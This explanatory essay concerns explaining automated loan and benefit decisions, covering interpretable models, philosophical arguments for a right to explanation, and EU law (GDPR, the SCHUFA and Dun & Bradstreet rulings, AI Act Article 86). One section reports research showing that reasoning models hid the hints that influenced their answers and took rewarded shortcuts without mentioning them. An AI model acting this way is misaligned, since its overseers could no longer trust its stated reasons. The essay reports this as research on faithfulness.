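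Some models that researchers call interpretable are also hard to read. Generalised additive models replace each fixed weight with a curve, so the first 10,000 euros of income can matter more than the next 10,000. More elaborate versions add a surface for each important pair of features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these curves and surfaces are often too irregular for a specialist to check against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative, which uses 15 simple shapes, predicted about as well as standard additive models on six datasets.

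#### Does readability cost accuracy?

Researchers can use credit data to test Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate. Studies of credit scoring mostly measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For about a decade, the standard reference was a 2015 comparison of 41 methods. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), it found that combining many models raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) has since compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The best was TabPFN-3, a large model trained in advance on artificial tables that uses a bank's past loans as examples when it makes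 a prediction. Its average AUC was 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and was the best of the older methods.

The gap to logistic regression, the readable method behind most traditional scorecards, can be larger. On six big datasets in which Baesens and colleagues set the default rate at 15%, logistic regression scored 0.716, CatBoost 0.770 and TabPFN-3 0.783. When the researchers removed defaults to lower the rate to 0.25%, logistic regression (0.689) slightly outperformed CatBoost (0.683), and TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718. Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate almost exactly, while TabPFN-3 underestimated it on all 14 datasets. This underestimate matters less for ranking applicants than for calculating a bank's expected losses.

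Logistic regression is one of the least flexible readable models, so these gaps probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *XNNTab* (2025), the gap between logistic regression and the opaque model XGBoost varied widely by dataset. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716 on a measure of classification accuracy. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942, but a decision tree, which people can in principle read, scored 0.844.

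Points tables are simpler but slightly less accurate. On a dataset of home-equity credit lines, Georgantas and Richiardi's tables had an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.789 for logistic regression and 0.801 for XGBoost. Across 1,000 pairs, each with one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, XGBoost would rank about 25 more pairs correctly than the points table. Whether that gain justifies using a model whose explanations nobody can check directly is a policy question, and the answer may differ between a credit card and a mortgage.

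A lender also can't know in advance which readable model will do best. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for problems with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a borrower will default. A lender that says readable models are too inaccurate should therefore be able to show that it tried several on its own data.

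### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write an explanation in plain words, which none of the other methods does by itself. Suppose the bank gives the applicant's file to a language model, which recommends refusal and writes that she has missed two payments. The model generates this explanation word by word, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the recommendation. The real influence might have been her postcode. Developers train models on human writing and on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a model can learn to write convincing reasons for refusing a loan without describing what led to its recommendation.

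Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can affect the answer because they become part of the model's input as it continues. But the answer can also depend on information that never appears in the text.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the question's technical data. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in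 39%.

In a second experiment, the team trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most settings it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Developers have since replaced both models, and later tests have produced different figures. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint experiment with DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, which still leaves about one in four influenced answers with no mention of the hint. The study suggests three reasons for the higher rate: its hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and its definition of an acknowledgement was broader. A single percentage therefore doesn't measure a model's general honesty. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention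 such cues significantly more often than models that don't reason in writing.

Training can make a model's written reasons less faithful. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

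A lender could make the same mistake. If it trained a model never to mention postcodes when explaining a refusal, the model might stop mentioning them but still use them in its decisions. Reading more of the explanations would not reveal this. The lender would have to run the same application through the model with a different postcode, many times if the output varies, and see whether the recommendation changed. The hint experiments work in much the same way, and both methods can detect only the influences that someone has thought to test.

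## Why might people be owed an explanation?

Explaining a model takes work, and an honest explanation may help an applicant overturn a bank's decision. Where no law requires an explanation, the bank could reasonably ask why it should give one. Philosophers have given several answers, which differ on who is owed an explanation and what it should include.

### Speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses IMPACT, a scoring model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The model was complex and secret, and dismissed teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

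Vredenburgh argues that people in the teachers' position have a right to an explanation. Her argument comes down to five premises:

1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules.
2. This interest is weighty enough to support a right when an institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid it.
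3. Opaque software and opaque bureaucracies threaten the interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

Self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and holding decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends on accountability, because a loan applicant has good reason to spend three years paying off debt only if she can expect the bank to correct its mistakes when she applies again.

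The premise about unavoidable institutions covers the state and also private companies that distribute something people can hardly do without. An applicant can turn down any one bank, but giving up credit altogether may mean giving up a home or an education. A film recommendation service would not owe its users an explanation on this argument, because the stakes are too low.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show that people need explanations and not just evidence. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for low-skilled service jobs that he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. The evidence was enough for the Behms, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. They would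 need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant before they could dispute it.

Vredenburgh has in mind more general explanations than those that LIME or a counterfactual search produces. The institution must state its rules in broad terms, give the main reasons for them, and tell people what generally helps someone satisfy them. The invented bank would say that it deducts points for missed payments because borrowers who miss payments default more often, and it would describe habits that help people repay. It would not have to reconstruct how its model arrived at one applicant's 50 points. This makes the requirement less burdensome, because the bank can decide with a complex model and explain with a simpler one.

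Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to find mistakes in individual cases if the rules themselves are wrong. An Australian government system known as Robodebt looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was rightly claiming benefits. Once public campaigns had made the method known, people could correct their debts without learning anything more about their own cases. Knowing the general rules would not, however, reveal the clerical error in the loan applicant's file.

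### Other grounds for the duty

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), as summarised by Huang and Grote, argue that people need recourse in order to plan. A loan may pay for a course that leads to a better job, so someone who can't tell how to get the loan can't plan for the job either. Many other goods therefore depend on recourse. It lets people reach their goals by design rather than luck, in a society whose rules are regular and understandable enough to plan around.

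This argument supports giving the applicant advice, but it is weaker when nothing she could do would change the result. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, replies that people can use an explanation even then. Someone who learns that an insurer rejected her because of an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system.

*What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2025) starts with what a decision maker owes people before anyone asks for an explanation. Grant and colleagues argue that the bank has duties of consideration towards the applicant, which concern both the evidence about her and how the bank takes her into account in deciding. Suppose she sends the bank a receipt proving that she made one of the two payments on time, and the software cannot read it. The bank has then ignored available evidence and wronged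 her, however well it explains its formula. On this view, opacity is objectionable when it leads to such failures. In a 2021 outline of the argument, the three philosophers warned that starting from transparency can obscure the more important question of what the person is due.

According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw (2025) takes the stricter view that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision, a requirement the bank's figures on past borrowers could not meet. They count Dishaw and Grant's team among the critics who think self-advocacy needs a more basic principle to support it.

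Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the duty to explain on power. Companies and governments increasingly use software to govern, that is, to set, apply and enforce an institution's rules. Lazar argues that any power over others threatens their freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to run their society together. Good results alone don't justify that power. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it.

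Lazar then argues that neither condition can hold in secret. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of the result. One constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Nobody can check whether he is a constable, so his order gives the passer-by no reason to obey, and the town has failed to give him any authority. Those who govern must therefore be able to show a reasonably competent citizen which rules and evidence they use, whether they treat like cases alike, and who is responsible.

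Lazar argues that those who use automated systems to govern others owe an explanation mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person the decision concerns. They need to be able to explain their decisions when called on, and explaining the system as a whole is often enough. This argument fits a benefits agency better than a small bank, which hardly governs anyone. A credit agency whose scores most lenders rely on is closer to what Lazar describes.

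### Do institutions owe this much?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) dispute the premise that explanations protect people better than the alternatives. They argue that in most cases an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also object that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science, without a good reason for the difference.

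Taylor's objections concern what a useful explanation would have to contain. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long history of borrowing. A long history might show that a person uses credit responsibly, or it might merely correlate with wealth, in which case the rule favours people who already have money. To judge whether the rule is fair, she needs to know the reason behind it. But Taylor argues that software has no reasons, so it cannot give her one.

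Taylor acknowledges that the bank has reasons but points out that companies usually keep them secret. This weakens her objection, because the bank can disclose them. The objection is stronger against a model that learned its own weights from data. The bank's only reason for counting a short borrowing history against someone may then be that doing so improved the predictions. That is still worth telling the applicant, who could ask whether the bank had checked if borrowing history is linked to wealth.

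Taylor also disputes the premise about the burden of providing explanations. She argues that taking the demand seriously would mean examining banks, schools, hospitals and police forces far more closely than anyone ever examined actuaries or bank managers. Vredenburgh answers that institutions already have similar duties. British employers, for example, must give particular reasons for a dismissal if asked. The two philosophers are partly discussing different kinds of explanation. An employer's duty to give its reasons is a modest precedent for Vredenburgh's general rules, but not for tracing why a model came to rely on each feature.

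A further objection is that having to explain decisions could make some of them worse. Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, consider decisions whose criteria people have to discover as they go along, as a firm might when choosing its first head of research. If the firm had to give reasons that outsiders could check, it might favour whatever was easy to document and choose a worse candidate. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness and trust can justify a full explanation in some cases. Their objection matters less for consumer loans, where lenders usually set the criteria in advance.

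### Is there a double standard?

People are often poor at explaining themselves too. A loan officer may sincerely believe that she refused an applicant because of his debts when the real reason was his accent. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) reviews evidence that human decisions are often opaque, and warns that critics may hold software to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are.

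Lazar replies that an institution can explain a decision without knowing what anyone was thinking. It can show which procedure the officer followed, what evidence she had and whether she treated similar applicants alike. Vredenburgh avoids the charge of a double standard because her argument applies equally to bureaucracies. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* similarly argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it.

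Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Scale is one plausible reason. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants who come to her, and they can try another bank. But if forty banks buy the same software, an applicant meets the same rule at all of them. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to help decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that owns it could tell engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness and so affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which no single judge could do.

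Scale mainly justifies closer scrutiny of the system, which auditors could carry out without contacting applicants. Uniformity also strengthens the individual's claim to an explanation, because applicants have to plan around a rule they meet everywhere. Conversely, Vredenburgh argues that if the government required banks to use several different scoring models, personal explanations of any one of them would matter less. Having more ways to get a loan would sometimes help a refused applicant more than an explanation would.

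### Can the applicant use what she learns?

Huang and Grote report that Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt whether lay people can make real use of explanations. Interpreting them correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the subject. The applicant would need both, for example, to interpret the SHAP figure of +5 for her debt ratio. If the doubt is justified, it threatens the core of Vredenburgh's argument, because an explanation that people cannot use does not help them advocate for themselves.

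Counterfactual explanations are easier to follow. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that sometime between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about how the past might have gone differently. But researchers have to determine by experiment whether an applicant can tell from such an explanation that the bank was wrong to refuse her.

Vredenburgh proposes giving people free expert help. She cites Indiana, which automated decisions on who was eligible for welfare. According to a state senator, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" used to call their caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but after the change they had nobody to call. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns, such as a personality test that keeps rejecting people with the same illness. Advisers' wages add to the cost of explanations,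 but Vredenburgh considers this tolerable because most of what an adviser needs to know is how the institution works, which is the same in every case.

Edwards and Veale (2018) argue in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that privacy law has long placed unreasonable burdens on ordinary people, and that a right to information about algorithms could create a "transparency fallacy", in which people appear to have a remedy but get little real help. They would keep individual rights but give more attention to impact assessments and to agencies that act on users' behalf.

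### Two difficult cases

Suppose the bank adopts a model that predicts defaults better than any other but that nobody can explain. The bank refuses an applicant who would in fact have defaulted.

Under Taylor's approach, which judges systems by their outcomes, nothing is wrong with this refusal as long as the model's results are fair overall. Under Vredenburgh's, the refusal is wrong because the applicant still can't learn how to qualify. When an institution distributes harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, she would forbid procedures whose rules people have no chance to understand. For benefits, she thinks abstract explanations may be enough if everyone is equally able to use them. Her verdict therefore depends on whether credit is an entitlement, and she reads US credit law as treating it like one. For Lazar, the bank need not explain the model's technical workings, but it must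 show that the model uses appropriate evidence and that a trivial change in the data would not have reversed the decision.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, consider it more useful to understand why a decision is correct than to see how the algorithm works. A bank that refused a loan might satisfy them by pointing to strong evidence that the applicant could not afford it, even if the bank could not say how the model had weighed that evidence.

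Many people would accept a medical treatment that works even if no one knew why. Lazar argues that they can still object to an accurate but unexplained loan refusal, because doctors can test a treatment in trials and usually want what their patients want. A bank's interests may conflict with the applicant's. The example assumes that the refusal was correct, but a real bank could not confirm this because it never observes whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Vredenburgh's later paper *Freedom at Work* imagines a society whose justice depends on being run by a system too complex for anyone to understand. In that society there would be no errors to correct, so explanations would mainly help people plan and have a say in the rules.

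Suppose a human official refuses someone a benefit without giving reasons. Vredenburgh and Lazar condemn this as they would opaque software. On Taylor's argument, the two cases differ at first, because an official, unlike software, has reasons that it makes sense to ask for. If those reasons stay hidden, she would again judge the outcomes instead.

The case becomes harder if the official gives reasons that a language model wrote. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) asks whether it is legal and moral to make justification this easy, and warns that generative AI could give overworked officials recommendations to rubber-stamp. A clear letter that cites the correct rule could satisfy Vredenburgh, who says that holding someone to account does not usually require knowing what motivated them. On Dishaw's view, the letter fails if its reasons were not the reasons for the decision.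 By the standard of Grant and colleagues, the official may have wronged the claimant by never considering her case.

### Could experts receive the explanation instead?

If the bank gave regulators its model, test results and training data, it might argue that it owed the applicant nothing more. Lazar's view comes closest to accepting this. When publishing the details would let people game a system, he would allow disclosure to the community's representatives instead, in confidence if necessary. Taylor's proposal also suits regulators, who can examine outcomes across thousands of applicants. She concedes, however, that it is unclear how well such checks would protect an individual's autonomy. On Grant and colleagues' view, inspectors could check whether a system gives people due consideration, but their findings would not make up for a failure to consider this applicant.

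The arguments from planning and self-advocacy leave less room for a substitute such as a regulator's approval, which doesn't tell the applicant what to do next. Vredenburgh wants experts to help people use their explanations, but the individual still holds the claim against the institution. Publishing the scoring rules would satisfy much of that claim. Dishaw's view requires more, because the applicant would still not know why she was refused.

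Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right to one. The clerical error in the applicant's case may not even be an example, since she could find it by reading her file, without an explanation. But only she could spot it there, because a regulator who read the file would see two missed payments and a correctly calculated score.

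## What must a person be told under European law?

The loan applicant needs to see her file and know what the bank did with it so that she can find the clerical error and use it to challenge the refusal. Article 15 of the GDPR gives her a right to both. She can ask for a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her, whatever kind of decision it made. If the decision was automated, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bank normally has one month to answer and generally can't charge her.

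The bank should have told her something before it decided, because the notices that Articles 13 and 14 require must contain the same "meaningful information". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Under its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), organisations must provide the Article 13 information when they obtain the data. The bank would therefore have to put it on or beside the application form, before there is a decision to explain.

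### Which decisions does the GDPR cover?

Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

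Recital 71, the part of the regulation's preamble that mentions online credit refusals, gives online recruitment without any human intervention as a second example. Other cases are less clear. The EDPB's guidelines do not rule out that a platform's choice of content to show a user could be a "decision", notably if it can have serious consequences for her. Businesses and their associations sent 18 of the 33 responses to the consultation on these guidelines. According to the EDPB (2026), they concentrated on practical matters, including how to apply Article 22. (When platforms remove content, a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires them to give reasons.)

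The word "solely" excludes many more decisions. If a loan officer weighs the applicant's score with other evidence and decides for herself, Article 22 does not apply. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result, so Article 22 still applies if an officer confirms every refusal with a click. Human intervention after a refusal must also be more than a formality. A reviewer who only reruns the formula will get 50 points again. To help the applicant, the reviewer has to look at her receipt for the payment that the bank recorded as missed.

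### The dispute over a right to explanation

Recital 71 also mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22 does not contain these words, and recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but create no rights by themselves. Lawyers and computer scientists therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, researchers at Oxford, argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would effectively create a "right to explanation," a phrase their article made popular. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's input features relate to its predictions.

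Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi based their narrower reading partly on the drafting history. The European Parliament's draft had put the right to an explanation in the binding text, and the final version moved it to the preamble. They also noted that Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, including "envisaged consequences", and concluded that it probably covered the same general information as the notices people receive before a decision.

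Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it and at least lets her exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that the system and the individual decision can be separated so easily. If a model always returns the same output for the same input, a complete account of the model, combined with the person's data, also explains her result. For example, anyone with the invented bank's formula and the applicant's file can work out her 50 points. The argument is less convincing for a model made of hundreds of decision trees, because the applicant could not do the calculation even if she had every detail.

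### When is a score already a decision?

The scholars had mostly discussed companies that make their own decisions, but in consumer credit, one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in case C-634/21, about the credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the information behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

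On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain it would fall on the lender, which usually lacks the relevant information, and not on the scoring agency that has it.

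The Court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on the score. If the hypothetical bank refused everyone with a low score from an agency, the applicant could demand an explanation from the agency. That right would be much less certain if the agency's score were one of ten features in the bank's own formula. SCHUFA has since introduced a different score, but the ruling applies to any company that supplies scores under the same conditions.

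### What the Court required of Dun & Bradstreet

The SCHUFA judgment established when a company that calculates scores must give an explanation, but not what the explanation must contain. The Court of Justice had put the Austrian dispute over the 10-euro phone contract on hold until it decided the SCHUFA case. In January 2024 the administrative court in Vienna replied to the Court of Justice that its questions were still open.

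The Vienna court had a practical problem. It had to enforce the 2019 ruling against Dun & Bradstreet, so it needed to specify exactly what the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, whose list included:

- the woman's data that went into the assessment, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

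The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court thought that anything less would be insufficient, because a company could then give false information without being caught.

The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a less technical standard. It began with the wording of Article 15 in different languages. Some versions, such as the Dutch and Portuguese, require "useful" information, while others emphasise its relevance or importance. The German and English words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has a certain value. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted both.

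The Court then considered the information's purpose. People can't properly express their views on an automated decision or contest it unless they understand the reasons for it, so the Court read the right to an explanation into Article 15. This reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's argument from purpose. The Court cited Recital 71 in support, but derived the right from a binding article, so the recital's weak legal status no longer mattered. Wachter and colleagues' point about scope still holds, because the ruling concerns only the kind of automated decision that Article 22 covers.

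The explanation must enable the person to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company doesn't have to disclose the whole algorithm, but the complexity of its system doesn't excuse it from giving an explanation.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which is information about how far a change in the woman's data would have led to a different result. The Court did not require this form of explanation or decide that one counterfactual would always be enough.

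The judgment is less helpful to people who want to check whether an explanation is true. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. It held that people can check their data under the general right of access, which is separate from the right to have the logic explained. Someone who receives a clear but false explanation may have no reason to doubt it, although the woman in Vienna had reason to because the company had described her credit standing as very good.

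#### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The GDPR's preamble says that access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but that this must not be used as a reason to withhold all information.

A company doesn't get to strike this balance itself. The authority or court that receives the disputed information decides, case by case, how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that such a rule is incompatible with the GDPR. (Drivers for Uber and Ola had already challenged similar claims of secrecy in Dutch courts.)

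The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves its application to national courts, so the Vienna court had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose to the woman.

### What the invented bank would have to write

Suppose the bank's software refused the applicant without any human involvement. A letter like this would probably meet the Court's standard:

"We used your income (30,000 euros), your missed payments (two) and your debt ratio (20 per cent). Every applicant starts with 50 points. Your income added 30, your missed payments took off 20 and your debt ratio took off 10. You scored 50 and needed 60. With one missed payment instead of two, you would have received the loan."

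The bank could also send the formula, since it is simple and the Court objected only to complex ones. It would still have to explain what the terms mean and which values it entered. A letter stating only that she would have received the loan with an income of 40,000 euros would be riskier. A court might accept it as a counterfactual, but she would not learn that missed payments and debt ratio also counted.

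If the bank used hundreds of decision trees, it could not satisfy the Court by printing them out. It might use LIME or SHAP to find the main factors and describe them in plain words. The Court did not discuss these methods, but its phrase "actually applied" poses a problem for approximations. In the earlier example, the model deducted nothing for one missed payment and 20 points for two or more, but LIME could estimate a steady deduction of 10 points per missed payment. That explanation would not tell an applicant the principle the bank applied to her.

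The applicant should ask for a copy of her data in the same letter, because a vague explanation might leave out the number of missed payments. Once she sees the mistake, she can demand that the bank correct it under Article 16 and contest the refusal under Article 22. She can also complain to the data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for any damage. None of this gives her a right to the loan, but the bank must reconsider its decision with the correct data, and under its formula she would then have 60 points.

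### The AI Act's separate right

The AI Act's right to explanation can help people who fall outside the GDPR's version because human judgement played too large a part in the decision about them. Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, so in the loan case the bank owes the explanation rather than the software firm, even if the firm knows the system much better.

The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding on public benefits. Article 86 excludes one entry on the list, systems used in critical infrastructure. A loan officer who refused a loan after considering the system's score and the applicant's payslips would have to explain what the score contributed and why she refused. *AI Act*, an August overview by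 Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement likewise does not stop a system from being classified as high-risk.

A developer can avoid the classification by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Kowalski notes that the developer makes this assessment itself. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and credit scoring is a form of profiling.

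Article 86 is also narrower than the GDPR because it applies only to AI. The GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, even by a formula written by hand. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, using techniques that include learning from data. The invented bank's formula arguably qualifies, since the software firm fitted it to records of past loans. If a manager had chosen the weights instead, the bank could argue that the AI Act did not apply.

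Article 86 also does not apply where the GDPR already provides the right. The table shows which parts of the loan case each law would probably cover, assuming Article 86 is in effect and the system is high-risk.

| How the bank decides | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses the loan alone | Yes, from the bank | No, because the GDPR already provides it |
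| An officer confirms every result without checking | Yes, from the bank | No, for the same reason |
| The bank relies heavily on an agency's score | Yes, from the agency | Possibly, from the bank, for its own part in the decision |
| An officer weighs the score with other evidence | Not guaranteed | Yes, from the bank |

In all four cases the applicant can still use the GDPR to get a copy of her data.

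The penalties differ too. A company that violates people's rights under the GDPR risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaches of Article 86. Each member state has to set its own penalties.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The July amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed sections 1 to 3 of chapter III but did not change Article 86 or its start date of 2 August 2026. Formally, the Article 86 right has applied since August, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not yet apply.

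An applicant could argue that the right is already usable. Lawmakers listed what they wanted to postpone, and Article 86 is not on the list. They justified the delay by saying that missing technical standards and national authorities would have made the obligations in those three sections much more expensive to meet. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell a customer why it refused her. Article 86 also refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring.

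The bank could reply that Annex III has no effect on its own. The systems on that list are high-risk because of Article 6, which is in section 1. Lawmakers exempted only one paragraph of Article 6 from the delay, under which the Commission issues guidelines on classification, so the paragraphs that classify systems as high-risk are still delayed. The bank's argument probably fits the wording better, though a court might hesitate to adopt a reading that leaves Article 86 without effect for 16 months.

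Even if the applicant won this argument, she would face two practical obstacles. Section 3 contains the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, so the bank need not tell her about the system. The developer's duty to supply instructions for use is in section 2, so the bank may lack the information it needs to answer her well.

Article 111 could also permanently exclude many systems from the right to an explanation under Article 86. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules took effect, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, and the wording makes no exception for Article 86. Before the amendment, the European Commission gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026. For credit scoring, it now appears to be 2 December 2027, which gives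 developers 16 more months to sell systems that may never be subject to the right.

The preamble to the July regulation extends the exemption to later copies of the same product. If the software firm sold its first scoring system in 2026, a bank could install an identical copy in 2029 and still rely on the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits claimant may eventually have a right that a loan applicant lacks.

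No official guidance has settled when Article 86 takes effect. In January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, announced that the EDPB and the Commission would issue joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act later that year. In June, *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. Until the matter is clear, an applicant loses nothing by citing both Article 15 of the GDPR and Article 86 in her request.

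### What consumer groups and businesses want

BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer organisations, wants the official guidelines to interpret Article 86 broadly. Its January paper, *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), demands that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. BEUC says a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should have to give reasons for refusing within a short fixed period, and that people should then be able to take what they learn to a market surveillance authority. If the guidelines prove insufficient, BEUC wants lawmakers to consider clarifying the Act.

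BEUC bases these demands on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. It points out that the AI Act also uses the word "meaningful" and argues that a right to complain is of little use to people who don't know what went wrong. In its view, an explanation should therefore reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight.

The argument from purpose is plausible, since the Court reasoned in the same way about the GDPR. But the two laws require explanations of different things. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and it is hard to count the quality of the training data as either. A company is also unlikely to volunteer that its human oversight doesn't work. BEUC's demand for a reasoned refusal is more modest and would be useful, because it would give the applicant something specific to challenge.

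Business groups have objected mainly to the timetable and cost of the high-risk rules as a whole. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises their positions before the July amendments. The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start a year after the technical standards were ready. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, proposed the fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 that lawmakers adopted. The Commission estimated that a later start would save businesses 68 to 204 million euros a year. Civil society groups had warned against reopening the Act, and BEUC criticised the delay.

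These objections are not aimed at explanations themselves. A bank can support delaying the rules on documentation and testing and still be willing to tell an applicant why it refused her. But because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, postponing the rules for that category has put the right to an explanation in doubt.

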